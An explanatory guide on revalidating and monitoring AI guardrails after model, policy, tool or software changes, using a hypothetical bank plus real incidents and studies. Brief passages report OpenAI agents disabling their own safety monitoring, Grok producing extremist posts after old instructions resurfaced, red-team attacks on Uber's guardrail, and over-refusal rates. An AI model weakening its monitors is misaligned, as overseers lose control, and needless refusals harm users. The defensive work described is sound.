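*Enmo Safety* (2026) used an automated process to propose and test changes to Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions. One new clause told the model not to refuse requests on general legal grounds if they fell outside a list of harms. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3% to 26.7%, and unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%. The process rejected two other clauses because unsafe behaviour rose to 2.2% and 3.3% in testing. But with about 90 test items, rates of 1.1%, 2.2% and 3.3% correspond to one, two and three failures, too few to show that either clause was harmful. The process also once rejected the useful clause because a platform error had deleted a test item, which raised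 the measured rate slightly, from one failure in 90 to one in 89.

The interface used to reach a model can affect its response as much as the wording of the prompt. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of pseudo-scientific statements. Through one interface, a model refused in all fifteen runs to score a claim about the "genetic integrity" of groups. Through the API, the connection developers use to build applications, the same version scored the claim 25 every time. If the bank tests a model on the supplier's website, it may learn little about how the model behaves in its own app.

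Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, shows how a system prompt can change by accident. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, had brought discarded instructions back into use. These required Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, so following them in a thread of extremist posts meant writing another extremist post.

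The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions in experiments. An automatic comparison between the approved instructions and the full text that reached the model would have exposed the old lines before release. Comparing the approved file only with its previous version would have missed them, because they came from elsewhere in the code.

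xAI's account may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Nobody outside the company has established how much each change contributed. Comparing texts would not have stopped the deliberate change, since xAI had approved it. For that, xAI would have needed to test how the chatbot replied to hostile threads.

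### Documents and tools

An assistant that searches a document library can give different answers whenever the library changes. Suppose a bank adds its complaint files to teach the assistant about common problems. A customer asks why transfers to Canada are slow, and the search returns a complaint that includes another customer's name and the amount that person sent. The input check allows the question because it is harmless. The source check approves an answer that repeats the private details because the complaint supports every word. Both checks work as designed, but their designers assumed the library contained only public documents.

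Tools can change in similar ways. Fan and colleagues identified eight types of change that break agents' stored procedures, including moved web addresses, new login methods, changed settings and changed data formats. They also collected 107 real examples from public software registries and changelogs.

A change in data format can disable even a fixed limit. Suppose the payment system reports amounts in cents, so the bank's software enforces the $500 limit by rejecting anything above 50,000. If the payment system switches to dollars, the unedited code will allow a payment of $50,000. It will still run and log a decision for every payment.

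Watching for every outside change would produce too many false alarms. When Fan and colleagues ran simple checks that treated any changed address, version or setting as a problem, 40% of the harmless cases set off an alarm. A changed version number might matter in an installation command but doesn't in a comment. Their monitor avoids such alarms by first identifying which values a procedure depends on, but even with the best model they tried, it missed about a quarter of the real problems.

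Giving a model tools can also change how it behaves. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside agent software for scientific work. Some combinations were much easier to attack than the model alone, and several of the largest increases in vulnerability came with fewer outright refusals. Among the combinations that became less safe, some scored higher on a test of difficult science questions and some scored lower, so a gain in ability did not guarantee safety.

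### The guardrail's own model, threshold and policy text

A threshold is meaningful only for the classifier the bank set it on. Suppose the supplier retrains the classifier and its scores come out slightly lower, so that a threshold of 0.5 now acts as 0.7 did before. In the earlier example, that would raise misses from 20 to 50 a day and cut false blocks from 9,990 to 2,997. Customers would complain less, and the bank might conclude that the update was an improvement.

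A guardrail that reads a written policy can change its verdicts when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a safety policy. Three people had to agree that each reworded policy had the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold as the original. Because a model's verdicts can vary even when the prompt stays the same, the researchers also ran identical prompts several times and subtracted that variation.

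| Judge | Verdicts that differed between identical runs | Extra changes after moving exceptions to the front | Changes after making the policy lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

A compliance team might move the exceptions into their own section at the front for readability. This edit had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini but changed 6% to 9% of the other small models' verdicts, beyond their normal variation. Ordinary traffic would probably show fewer changes, because half of the cases from the larger benchmark were deliberately ambiguous. But all four small models also changed some verdicts on clear cases.

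GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, changed no more verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning than when the same test was repeated. Weng and colleagues still call it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases with an equivalent policy. Much of that share is probably chance, since rewording added nothing to the model's normal variation. A larger model may therefore solve the wording problem, but one model is weak evidence, and a guardrail that checks a million messages a day usually has to be small and cheap.

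The wording of the question put to a guardrail can affect its results more than the wording of the policy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked general-purpose models to flag unsafe content. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless items with the original instructions and 49% with a paraphrase. On an ethics benchmark, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut Gemma-2-9B's false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised its misses from 6% to 46%. The paraphrase hardly affected Gemma or a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, so engineers can't assume that an edit harmless with one model will be harmless with another.

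The measuring tool can change too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that a judge model's strictness depended on whether its instructions called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". The study doesn't establish which description gives more accurate results. If the bank's measured miss rate doubles between March and June, somebody should check for changes to the judge's instructions before adjusting the guardrail.

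The guarded system might alter the guardrail's settings. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI described agents weakening the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A guardrail's settings therefore need protection from the system it guards.

### Users and attackers

People find new uses for an assistant after its release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a priority in its tests. The bank's customers might ask about fees at first and later ask how to hide money from a violent partner. That question resembles one a criminal might ask about concealing money, and the bank's test set may contain nothing like it.

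A guardrail's overall miss rate can rise when the mix of violations changes, even if it catches each kind as well as before. Suppose it misses 2% of familiar violations but half of the messages in a new scam. When the scam makes up 100 of the day's 1,000 violations, the guardrail misses 18 familiar violations and 50 scam messages. That is 68 in all, more than three times the bank's limit. But the number of blocked messages falls by only 0.4%, from 10,970 to 10,922 a day, which is too little to notice on a chart, because most blocks are false ones.

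Attackers tend to repeat the messages that get past the guardrail, so over time a larger share of violations will be of the kinds it misses.

Legitimate customers adapt as well. A customer whose fraud report is wrongly blocked may phone the bank next time. If enough customers do this, the measured false-block rate will fall because the people the guardrail wrongly blocked have stopped using the assistant.

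### New laws and company rules

A rule change can suddenly make a guardrail wrong even if the guardrail, the model and the traffic stay the same. Suppose the bank has allowed the question "Is your savings account better than a bond?" Its regulator then decides that such comparisons count as investment advice. If 2,000 customers a day ask for one, the number of violations rises from 1,000 to 3,000 a day, and a classifier trained on the old labels will keep allowing these questions.

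The bank's old test set will not reveal this, because it still labels these questions as legitimate. A guardrail that ignored the new rule would score the same as before, and one that enforced it would score worse. Someone has to relabel the affected messages before the test is useful again.

A guardrail that reads its policy should adapt when the bank edits the text. The models Weng and colleagues tested do respond to edits, as the last column of the table above shows. When the researchers made a strict policy lenient, nearly every verdict that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard usually kept enforcing a deleted rule, but that test removed only one rule instead of softening the whole policy.

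The same edit changed 32% of one model's verdicts and 70.5% of another's. At most one of those figures can be right for the same policy, so the bank has to check how many of a guardrail's verdicts changed as well as whether they changed in the right direction.

### Software faults

Some guardrails fail for reasons unrelated to AI. A server may receive the wrong settings, or a new type of message may bypass the check. If the fault affects only part of the traffic, the rest still produces the usual scores, blocks and response times, so the totals look normal.

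Three overlapping faults of this kind affected Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes lower-quality answers and does not mention any safety filter failures, but the same faults could affect a guardrail that runs on a language model.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach all of the company's own platforms until 16 September.

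The second fault, from 25 August to 2 September, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In late August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The change exposed a deeper bug in the same process, which appeared only with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic withdrew the change from the affected models between 4 and 12 September.

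Anthropic found the faults through users' complaints. Its own evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Misrouting was also rare at first. If 500 test prompts had gone to Sonnet 4 at random in early August, only about four would have reached the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while a tester might have had none.

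Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and by running evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. Continuous tests would probably have caught the routing fault by the end of August, when it affected up to one request in six. A fault that affects less than 1% of requests is much harder to find. It may also do more damage to a guardrail than to an assistant, because a guardrail often returns a single word and has no room to correct itself, as an assistant can in a long answer.

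Companies that use Microsoft's Copilot Chat assistant can set a data-protection policy that stops it from processing emails labelled confidential. In early 2026, a code error let Copilot use such emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected.

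Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault, but the fix was still rolling out to some customers on 19 February. For those customers, the control had failed for at least four weeks, possibly longer, since Microsoft has not made clear when the fault began.

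Microsoft told The Stack that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its data protection policies had "remained intact". Even if that is accurate, the policy did not keep those emails out of Copilot, which is what companies relied on it to do. An administrator who checked the settings during those weeks would have found the policy switched on and the labels in place.

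A simple test would have revealed the fault. Office365ITPros labelled an email about an invented project as confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot about the project. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. Microsoft could have run the same test on every mail folder before each release, and any customer could have run it daily.

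## How is a guardrail checked again after a change?

The bank decides in advance how much revalidation each kind of change needs, because it could hardly change anything if it had to repeat every test each time. If it repeated no tests, it would be relying on results for the old version of the system.

| Change | Revalidation | What the bank tests |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the main model | Full | Every guardrail, the whole chain and resistance to a red team |
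| The assistant gains the power to change a phone number | Full | Everything above, after a new risk assessment |
| A new classifier replaces the old one | Full for that guardrail | Error rates, thresholds, time-outs and overlap with the other layers |
| Compliance staff rewrite one rule | Partial | All messages for that rule and some for every other rule |
| The bank adds complaint files to the document library | Partial | The source check and leaks of personal details |
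| A designer changes the colour of the chat window | None | Nothing, but the bank records the change |

When the bank rewrites one rule, it needs to test the others too, because new wording in one part of a policy can change a guardrail's verdicts elsewhere. It would also need to test a new design for the payment confirmation screen, even though the screen involves no AI, because the bank relies on customers to read it. Since small changes add up, the bank also repeats the full validation once a year regardless.

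In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose a comparable scheme for AI suppliers. A supplier would repeat its full evaluation if a change moved the model's abilities or refusals past a set threshold, or gave it a new dangerous ability. If only the general pattern of answers shifted, the supplier would update its documentation. If the supplier altered a component such as the system prompt, a classifier or the search system, it would have to disclose the change within a fixed time.

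The component rule is the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it edits a system prompt but has to measure behaviour to detect a shift. But disclosure is too weak a response for the bank. The update that restored Grok's old instructions was a component change, and announcing it would not have revealed its effects.

Engineers can make routine changes faster if the validators approve the test method beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes and then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The bank's validators could likewise agree that engineers may add a phrase to a pattern rule whenever the changed rule passes a fixed set of tests.

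*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule. When a supplier releases a new model version, the company suspends the affected AI agent until it passes validation again, with no exceptions in the two highest risk tiers. This makes sense if the new version has already replaced the old one. But if the bank can stay on the old version, the release doesn't affect its customers, and suspending the assistant would only cause an outage.

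### Version records and fixed versions

The bank can apply these rules only if it knows that something has changed. It therefore numbers every release and stores the complete guardrail configuration under that number, along with the main model's version, the system prompt, the tool settings and the date of the document library. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends logging which model version produced each decision. If a customer complains in March about a message blocked in January, staff can run the message through the January configuration.

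The bank's software can also compute a checksum, a short code that changes if even one character of the configuration changes. Comparing the running configuration's checksum with that of the version the validators approved reveals unapproved edits within minutes.

For the main model, the bank relies on pinning, which means requesting one fixed version by its full name. Anthropic states that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that an updated version gets a new name. Some of its older models have a short name that points to the most recent dated version, so a developer who used it could get a different model without changing the code. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Chinese company DeepSeek kept one name for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

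Abraham and Bucknall checked how nine suppliers handle model versions. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document names that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of which version each short name currently refers to. Eight publish release notes, but only two of them flag changes that matter for safety. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one described in its safety report. Such verification would be technically possible, since Replicate, a company that hosts other firms' models, names each version with a code computed from its contents.

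Pinning a model's name also doesn't guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 degraded answers from models whose names had not changed. The same model can behave differently at another host. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. The bank should treat a move between hosts as a change of model.

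Pinned versions expire, too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. Microsoft lets customers of its government cloud either switch to another version automatically on the retirement date or opt out, in which case requests start to fail. A bank that ignores the notice will end up with either an untested model or no assistant. Sixty days is enough for a full revalidation if the test set is ready, but probably not if the bank has to write one. Retirement can also remove the old version that the bank planned to go back to if the new one goes wrong.

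### When the supplier changes something without notice

A customer can sometimes detect an unannounced change to a model cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They asked each service for one word or piece of a word, and for the probabilities the model assigned to its top candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift in their average suggests that the model or the software running it has changed.

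The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten suppliers, and none among OpenAI's 19 services. That is a little under one change per service per year. They could not confirm the changes. Two of the suppliers they asked declined to give details and two did not reply. But in laboratory tests with known changes, the method detected small ones at least as well as 100 algebra questions did. At GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost 14 cents a year instead of $332.

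Only 23% of the services reachable on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return the figures the method needs. The method also can't show what changed or whether the change matters. The bank can use it as an alarm that starts a proper test. Where the figures aren't available, the bank can send a fixed set of test messages every day instead.

For such tests, *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the system's decision differs between two versions. If 30 of 2,000 messages now get a different decision, the share is 1.5%, and staff know which 30 to read. Some of the changes may be improvements. But the measure misses changes within an answer. If the assistant still answers a question about fees but now gives the wrong fee, the decision is "answer" both times. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on a fresh set of messages as well as the lasting set.

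*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how a customer might use the results. The customer sets minimum standards in advance for each category of risk, tests each category separately, and blocks an update that falls below any of them, even if its average score is good. But blocking an update works only if the customer can keep the old version. When a supplier changes a model without changing its name, customers are already using the new version by the time the test fails.

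The bank therefore needs a fallback that it has already validated, such as a pinned model from another supplier. Until the fallback takes over, the bank can limit the assistant to questions about fees, as it does when a guardrail times out.

A silent change is also hard to tell from chance. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts on several Claude models, three to five times each. One database function passed every test one day and failed a test the next, and they took this as a sign of a silent change. But identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so ordinary variation is just as plausible an explanation. They also concede that they chose their pass marks by intuition.

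A contract can prevent some of these problems. FINOS advises financial firms to require advance notice of new versions, detailed release notes, the right to pin a version and a way to test its replacement. The bank should also get written permission to run its own tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine suppliers either restrict benchmarking or restrict use by competitors in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

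### How Uber releases a new policy

When the bank makes the change itself, it can control each step. Uber's guardrail has one of the best-documented release processes, which Pal and colleagues describe in enough detail for another company to copy. Suppose the bank followed this process when changing its guardrail to let its assistant answer questions about disputed card payments.

The live guardrail reads a frozen snapshot of the policy. To change the policy, staff copy it and edit the copy, so an unfinished draft can't affect customers. The edited copy then becomes a new snapshot, which stays the same through every later stage so that the released text is the text that was tested.

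Engineers study one group of examples, the discovery pool, to decide what to change. At the bank, this pool would include questions about disputes that the current policy blocks. A program can group the errors and suggest new wording, but it cannot change labels, approve its own suggestion or alter the live policy. The change is then tested on separate, held-out examples to determine whether it is good enough. Uber keeps near-duplicates, related conversations and variants of one attack campaign in the same pool.

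The held-out examples come in three pools. One contains settled cases, such as "What is my balance?", which every version must get right. Another contains attacks and borderline cases, such as someone disputing a payment on another person's card. The last is a sample of live messages, labelled with the help of a judge model and human reviewers. The new policy must meet preset thresholds in all three pools, so catching more attacks can't make up for blocking more ordinary customers.

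If the new policy passes, an independent reviewer decides whether it can go live. Uber then runs it in shadow mode on a sample of real traffic, recording its verdicts but still acting on the old policy's. If the bank did this with 10% of its messages for a week, it could test the new policy on about 700,000 messages without putting customers at risk.

Staff would read messages on which the two policies disagree. A disagreement does not show which policy is right, and a violation that both policies allow will not appear in the comparison. Shadow mode also can't show how customers react to a block, since no customer receives one.

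The next stage is limited enforcement, in which the new policy makes real decisions for a small part of the traffic. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand which results would stop such a release. At the bank, 1% of traffic is 10,000 messages a day, about ten of them violations. If the new policy wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate messages instead of 0.1%, blocks would rise from about 20 a day to 110, and staff would notice by the evening. If its miss rate rose from 2% to 10%, it would miss one violation a day instead of one every five days, and probably nobody would notice. Limited enforcement is a good test for false blocks and software faults, but the evidence about misses has to come mainly from the test set.

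If something goes wrong, Uber stops the release and restores the previous snapshot. This rollback is quick because the old snapshot still exists and the policy is separate from the software that runs the model. A rollback can't retrieve money already sent to the wrong person, so the bank should apply the new policy to payments last.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes a similar process at Cisco, which sells guardrails to other companies. Cisco runs each new version of a guardrail beside the old one, moves customers across gradually, and never edits a released version. A new detection model goes through several days or weeks of checks, including shadow mode. A new pattern rule can skip shadow mode because its effect is easier to predict and Cisco can scan every stored message to see which verdicts the rule changes.

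The lighter path matters during an attack, because a week of checks leaves the bank exposed for that week. Sangfor, the company behind *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, has gone further and automated the release of its guardrail's updates. Over two months, the system released protection against 14 of 15 new threats on its own. This is faster than Uber's process, but a wrong update could block thousands of customers before anyone looks at it. The bank might let an emergency rule go live at once but have it expire after 24 hours unless a person approves it.

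### How well Uber's guardrail did

Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four kinds of assistant, covering office work, team chat, banking and travel. They used 2,000 of them for the main comparison, leaving out 180 that mix a permitted request with a forbidden one. The guardrail should block 996 of the 2,000.

| Policy given to the guardrail | Accuracy | Misses, out of 996 | False blocks, out of 1,004 |
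|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 85.7% | 249 (25.0%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| List of permitted purposes | 93.2% | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| The same list, refined once | 95.9% | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Permitted and forbidden purposes | 94.9% | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |

Pal and colleagues conclude that a list of forbidden purposes adds nothing useful to the refined list. It cut misses by more than half, but on the bank's traffic it would prevent 27 misses a day while adding about 46,000 false blocks, or 1,700 for each extra violation caught. That would be far too many for ordinary violations. Even the refined list alone would block about 36,000 legitimate messages a day, 36 times the bank's limit, if the benchmark's rates held on the bank's traffic.

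The guardrail blocked 92% of the 180 mixed messages, which have both forbidden and permitted parts. Whether those blocks count as errors depends on the policy. For the same guardrail behavior, the false-block rate stays at 3.6% if the policy is to block any message with a forbidden part, but rises to 17.1% if the policy is to allow mixed messages.

Uber rejected the smallest model because it blocked too many legitimate messages. It also rejected a slower model that allowed only 7% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 15% for the model it deployed. The guardrail checks both inputs and outputs, so any delay occurs twice. Uber wanted nine in ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. The slower model typically took 150 milliseconds, and the deployed one took 95.

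Besides being faster, the deployed model approved slightly more legitimate messages than the slower one, which approved 96% to 99%. The difference in false blocks could outweigh the difference in misses for a service with few attacks. If the guardrail protects payments, halving the attacks that get through would justify an extra tenth of a second. Uber has since moved to a faster serving system, on which the deployed model typically takes about 25 milliseconds or less, not counting network time. Uber gives no new figure for the slower model, which might now be fast enough.

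The benchmark cannot detect errors in the guardrail's list of permitted purposes, because its labels come from that list. If the bank's list left out reports of stolen cards, the benchmark would label those reports as forbidden and count blocking them as correct.

Uber also refined the list by studying errors on the benchmark and then reported results on the same benchmark. To test whether this inflated the gain, the researchers describe a separate check in an appendix. They split the messages in half, tested the original list on one half, refined it using the errors, and tested the refined list on the other half. The miss rate was 11.0% for the original list and 4.8% for the refined one. If the split was random, a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, so most of the gain seems real. In another test, with the messages split into three parts, the miss rate fell from 5.1% to 2.7%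 after a second round of refinement, which could be luck, and false blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

Even this check may be too favourable. Only 83% of the messages in the main part of the benchmark are unique, and Pal and colleagues do not report keeping duplicates in the same half, so the engineers may already have studied some of the "unseen" messages.

Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in live use, but they give no sample sizes. Supporting a miss rate below 2% takes about 150 confirmed violations if the guardrail misses none of them, and more if it misses any. It is also unclear whether the false-block rate includes prompts rejected for their length. In a sample of 23,738 prompts, 2.1% were too long for the guardrail, and the system rejected them without checking their content. If most of those came from ordinary users, counting them as false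 blocks would push the rate above 1%.

The tests also do not cover instructions hidden in documents that the assistant retrieves, attacks spread over several messages, or the steps an assistant takes between receiving a request and answering. If the bank's assistant called the payment system halfway through a task, a guardrail that checks only the first message and the final answer would detect a problem too late to stop the call.

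Pal and colleagues tested the guardrail against attackers who know the defence. They had other AI models attack it and gave some of them the exact list of permitted purposes. The guardrail still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the strongest attacker. However, the attacking models refused to write a first attack between 17% and 71% of the time, so a person with the same knowledge might do better.

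### Comparing two versions on the same messages

Uber's held-out check tested each version on different messages, and one half may have been slightly easier than the other. A paired comparison avoids this by testing both versions on the same messages. Suppose the bank tests an old and a new guardrail on the same 1,000 violations.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
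| **Old version catches it** | 973 | 12 |
| **Old version misses it** | 4 | 11 |

The old version misses 15 violations (1.5%) and the new one misses 23 (2.3%). The versions agree on 984 messages, so the comparison depends on the other 16. If the versions were equally good, each of those 16 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of 12 or more favouring the old version would be 3.8%. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of the new version doubles this, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.077.

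This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when two methods differ on fewer than 25 items and an approximation when they differ on more. If the bank treated the two results as if they came from separate sets of messages, the p-value would be about 0.19, because the calculation would ignore that both versions faced the same easy and difficult cases.

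*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided test, since someone checking an update only needs to know whether it is worse. For the same 16 messages, this test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is a significant worsening at the usual cut-off of 0.05. A two-sided test does not show a significant worsening, so the bank has to choose the test before it sees the results.

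A more serious mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Suppose the new version is worse, and three-quarters of all disagreements go against it. With 16 disagreements, a two-sided test would detect this only 40% of the time. A smaller test would detect it even less often, so a team that wanted its update approved could get a reassuring result by testing less.

The bank can avoid this by changing what the new version has to prove. Before the test, it sets the largest worsening it will tolerate, called a non-inferiority margin. It can accept 20 misses a day and the old version produces about 15, so there is room for five more, or 0.5 percentage points. The new version passes only if the test rules out a larger worsening. An approximate upper 95% limit is:

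upper limit = [(b − c) + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n)] ÷ n

Here b is the number of violations only the new version misses, c is the number only the old version misses, and n is the number of messages. With b = 12, c = 4 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 1.5 percentage points, or 15 extra misses a day, so the new version fails.

The new version would have failed even if the 16 disagreements had split eight to eight, because the upper limit would still have been about 0.7 points. A thousand messages are too few for this margin. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 1.6% of messages, the bank needs about 4,000 messages to give the new version an 80% chance of passing.

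For severe violations, the margin would have to be so small that the test would be impractical. A margin of 0.05 points could require 50,000 messages, even if the versions disagreed on only 0.2% of them. A simpler rule is to stop the release whenever the new version misses a severe violation that the old one caught, until someone finds out why.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing messages on which two versions are unlikely to disagree, because they use testing resources without helping the comparison. This suits the small technical changes they studied, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely. It is riskier when a bank replaces a guardrail, because the new model may fail on a message that every earlier version handled correctly.

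Staff should also read the messages behind the totals, because a better total score can hide many new failures. In one comparison in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a newer Qwen model scored 2.1 points higher than its predecessor on 3,000 difficult questions, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses. If ten of the bank's 12 newly missed messages concern the same rule, the engineers may be able to fix the new version by rewriting that rule.

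Finally, small increases in the miss rate may add up over several updates, even if each is within the allowed margin. If six updates each raise the miss rate by 0.3 points, each could pass a comparison with the version before it while the miss rate climbs from 1.5% to 3.3%. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one it first approved and rejecting any version that exceeds the 2% limit, even if it differs little from the previous version.

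## How can failures be found while the system is in use?

Live messages arrive without labels, so the bank has to look for errors by reading messages, following up complaints and sending its own test messages. Each method leaves some failures undetected, and the hardest to find are messages the guardrail should have flagged but didn't.

### What a dashboard shows

A monitoring dashboard usually shows how many messages the guardrail allowed and blocked, how long the checks took and which configuration was running. This information exposes many software faults. For example, if the assistant answers a million messages but the guardrail checks only 940,000, some messages are bypassing it.

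The same figures don't show how often the guardrail is wrong. Suppose a new scam raises misses from 20 to 200 a day. In the same week, many customers ask harmless tax refund questions that resemble fraud, so false blocks rise too.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 980 | 800 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 9,990 | 10,170 |
| All messages blocked | 10,970 | 10,970 |
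| Misses | 20 | 200 |

The block rate is 1.097% in both weeks, although ten times as many violations get through.

For Uber's guardrail, Pal and colleagues use block rates, and differences between the decisions of the live policy and one in shadow mode, to choose which messages to investigate. To measure error rates, they require messages with known labels or a sample that people have judged independently.

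### Why random review finds false blocks but not misses

Reading a random sample works well for finding false blocks. If staff read 300 of the day's 10,970 blocked messages, about 273 will be legitimate, and the bank can estimate the guardrail's precision to within about three percentage points.

Misses are much rarer among allowed messages. The guardrail allows about 989,000 messages a day, 20 of which are misses, so a random sample of 3,000 contains 0.06 misses on average. On 94 days out of 100, the reviewers will find nothing. A clean sample is also weak evidence, because by the 3/n rule it is compatible with a miss in every 1,000 allowed messages, or 989 a day, nearly 50 times the bank's limit. To find three misses a day on average, staff would have to read about 148,000 messages. At one minute each, that would take almost 2,500 hours.

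### Looking where misses are more likely

The bank can instead review more of the messages that the guardrail nearly blocked. Suppose 10,000 allowed messages scored just below the threshold and contain 12 of the 20 misses, while the other 979,000 contain eight. If staff read 2,000 from the first group and 1,000 from the second, they will find about 2.4 misses a day, 40 times as many as with a random sample of the same size.

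The bank weights each miss it finds to estimate the day's total. It read one in five of the high-scoring messages, so each miss there counts as five, and one in 979 of the others, so each miss there counts as 979. On most days, staff find two or three misses in the first group and none in the second, which gives an estimate of 10 or 15 when the true total is 20. About once every four months, they find one in the second group and the estimate jumps to almost 1,000.

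*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this pattern when estimating how often models write faulty code. When the sample covered the failures poorly, weighted estimates were far below the true count, or far above it if a single rare failure appeared. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by mixing ordinary random sampling into the targeted sample. If half of the bank's 3,000 reviews were random, no single miss could count as more than about 660 misses. The estimate would be steadier but still too coarse to measure 20 misses. The bank should therefore use targeted review to find examples to fix, and be cautious about using it to estimate a total.

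A second detector can search the messages that the first one scored as safe. Because it runs after the customer has had an answer, it can be slower and more thorough. Suppose it flags 60% of the misses and 0.5% of the legitimate messages that the guardrail allowed. Staff would have about 4,960 flagged messages a day, and 12 of them would be misses, or one in 413, compared with one in 49,000 in a random sample. The second detector will still overlook violations that are hard for every detector, and Young's tests suggest there are many.

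Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Users' reports exposed both Anthropic's server faults and the error in Microsoft's Copilot. But complaints are mostly about false blocks and bad answers. A fraudster who gets a neighbour's account balance from the system won't complain, and the neighbour may never find out. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, and moving a button can double it.

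Incident reports let investigators trace a harm back to a guardrail failure. When the bank's fraud team investigates a stolen payment, it can check whether the thief used the assistant and find the conversation. This confirms misses, including some that every detector scored as safe. But it takes weeks, and it works only if someone notices the loss and connects it to the assistant.

Probes are the quickest way to find failures. A probe is a test message with a known right answer that the bank sends through the live system. The bank picks violations that the guardrail blocked every time in validation, so a single allowed probe suggests a fault. If a fault makes 1% of messages skip the guardrail, 200 probes a day have an 87% chance of revealing it on the first day. If the fault affects 0.1% of messages, the chance is 18%.

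Probes have to take the same route as customers' messages. The bank should send them from different regions and versions of its app, because a fault may affect only some servers. It should use test accounts, so that a failed probe can't move real money, and leave probes out of its traffic statistics. Neither the guardrail nor the main model should receive a label that marks a message as a probe. Even then, probes only show whether the guardrail still blocks violations the bank already knows about, so they would not reveal the new scam.

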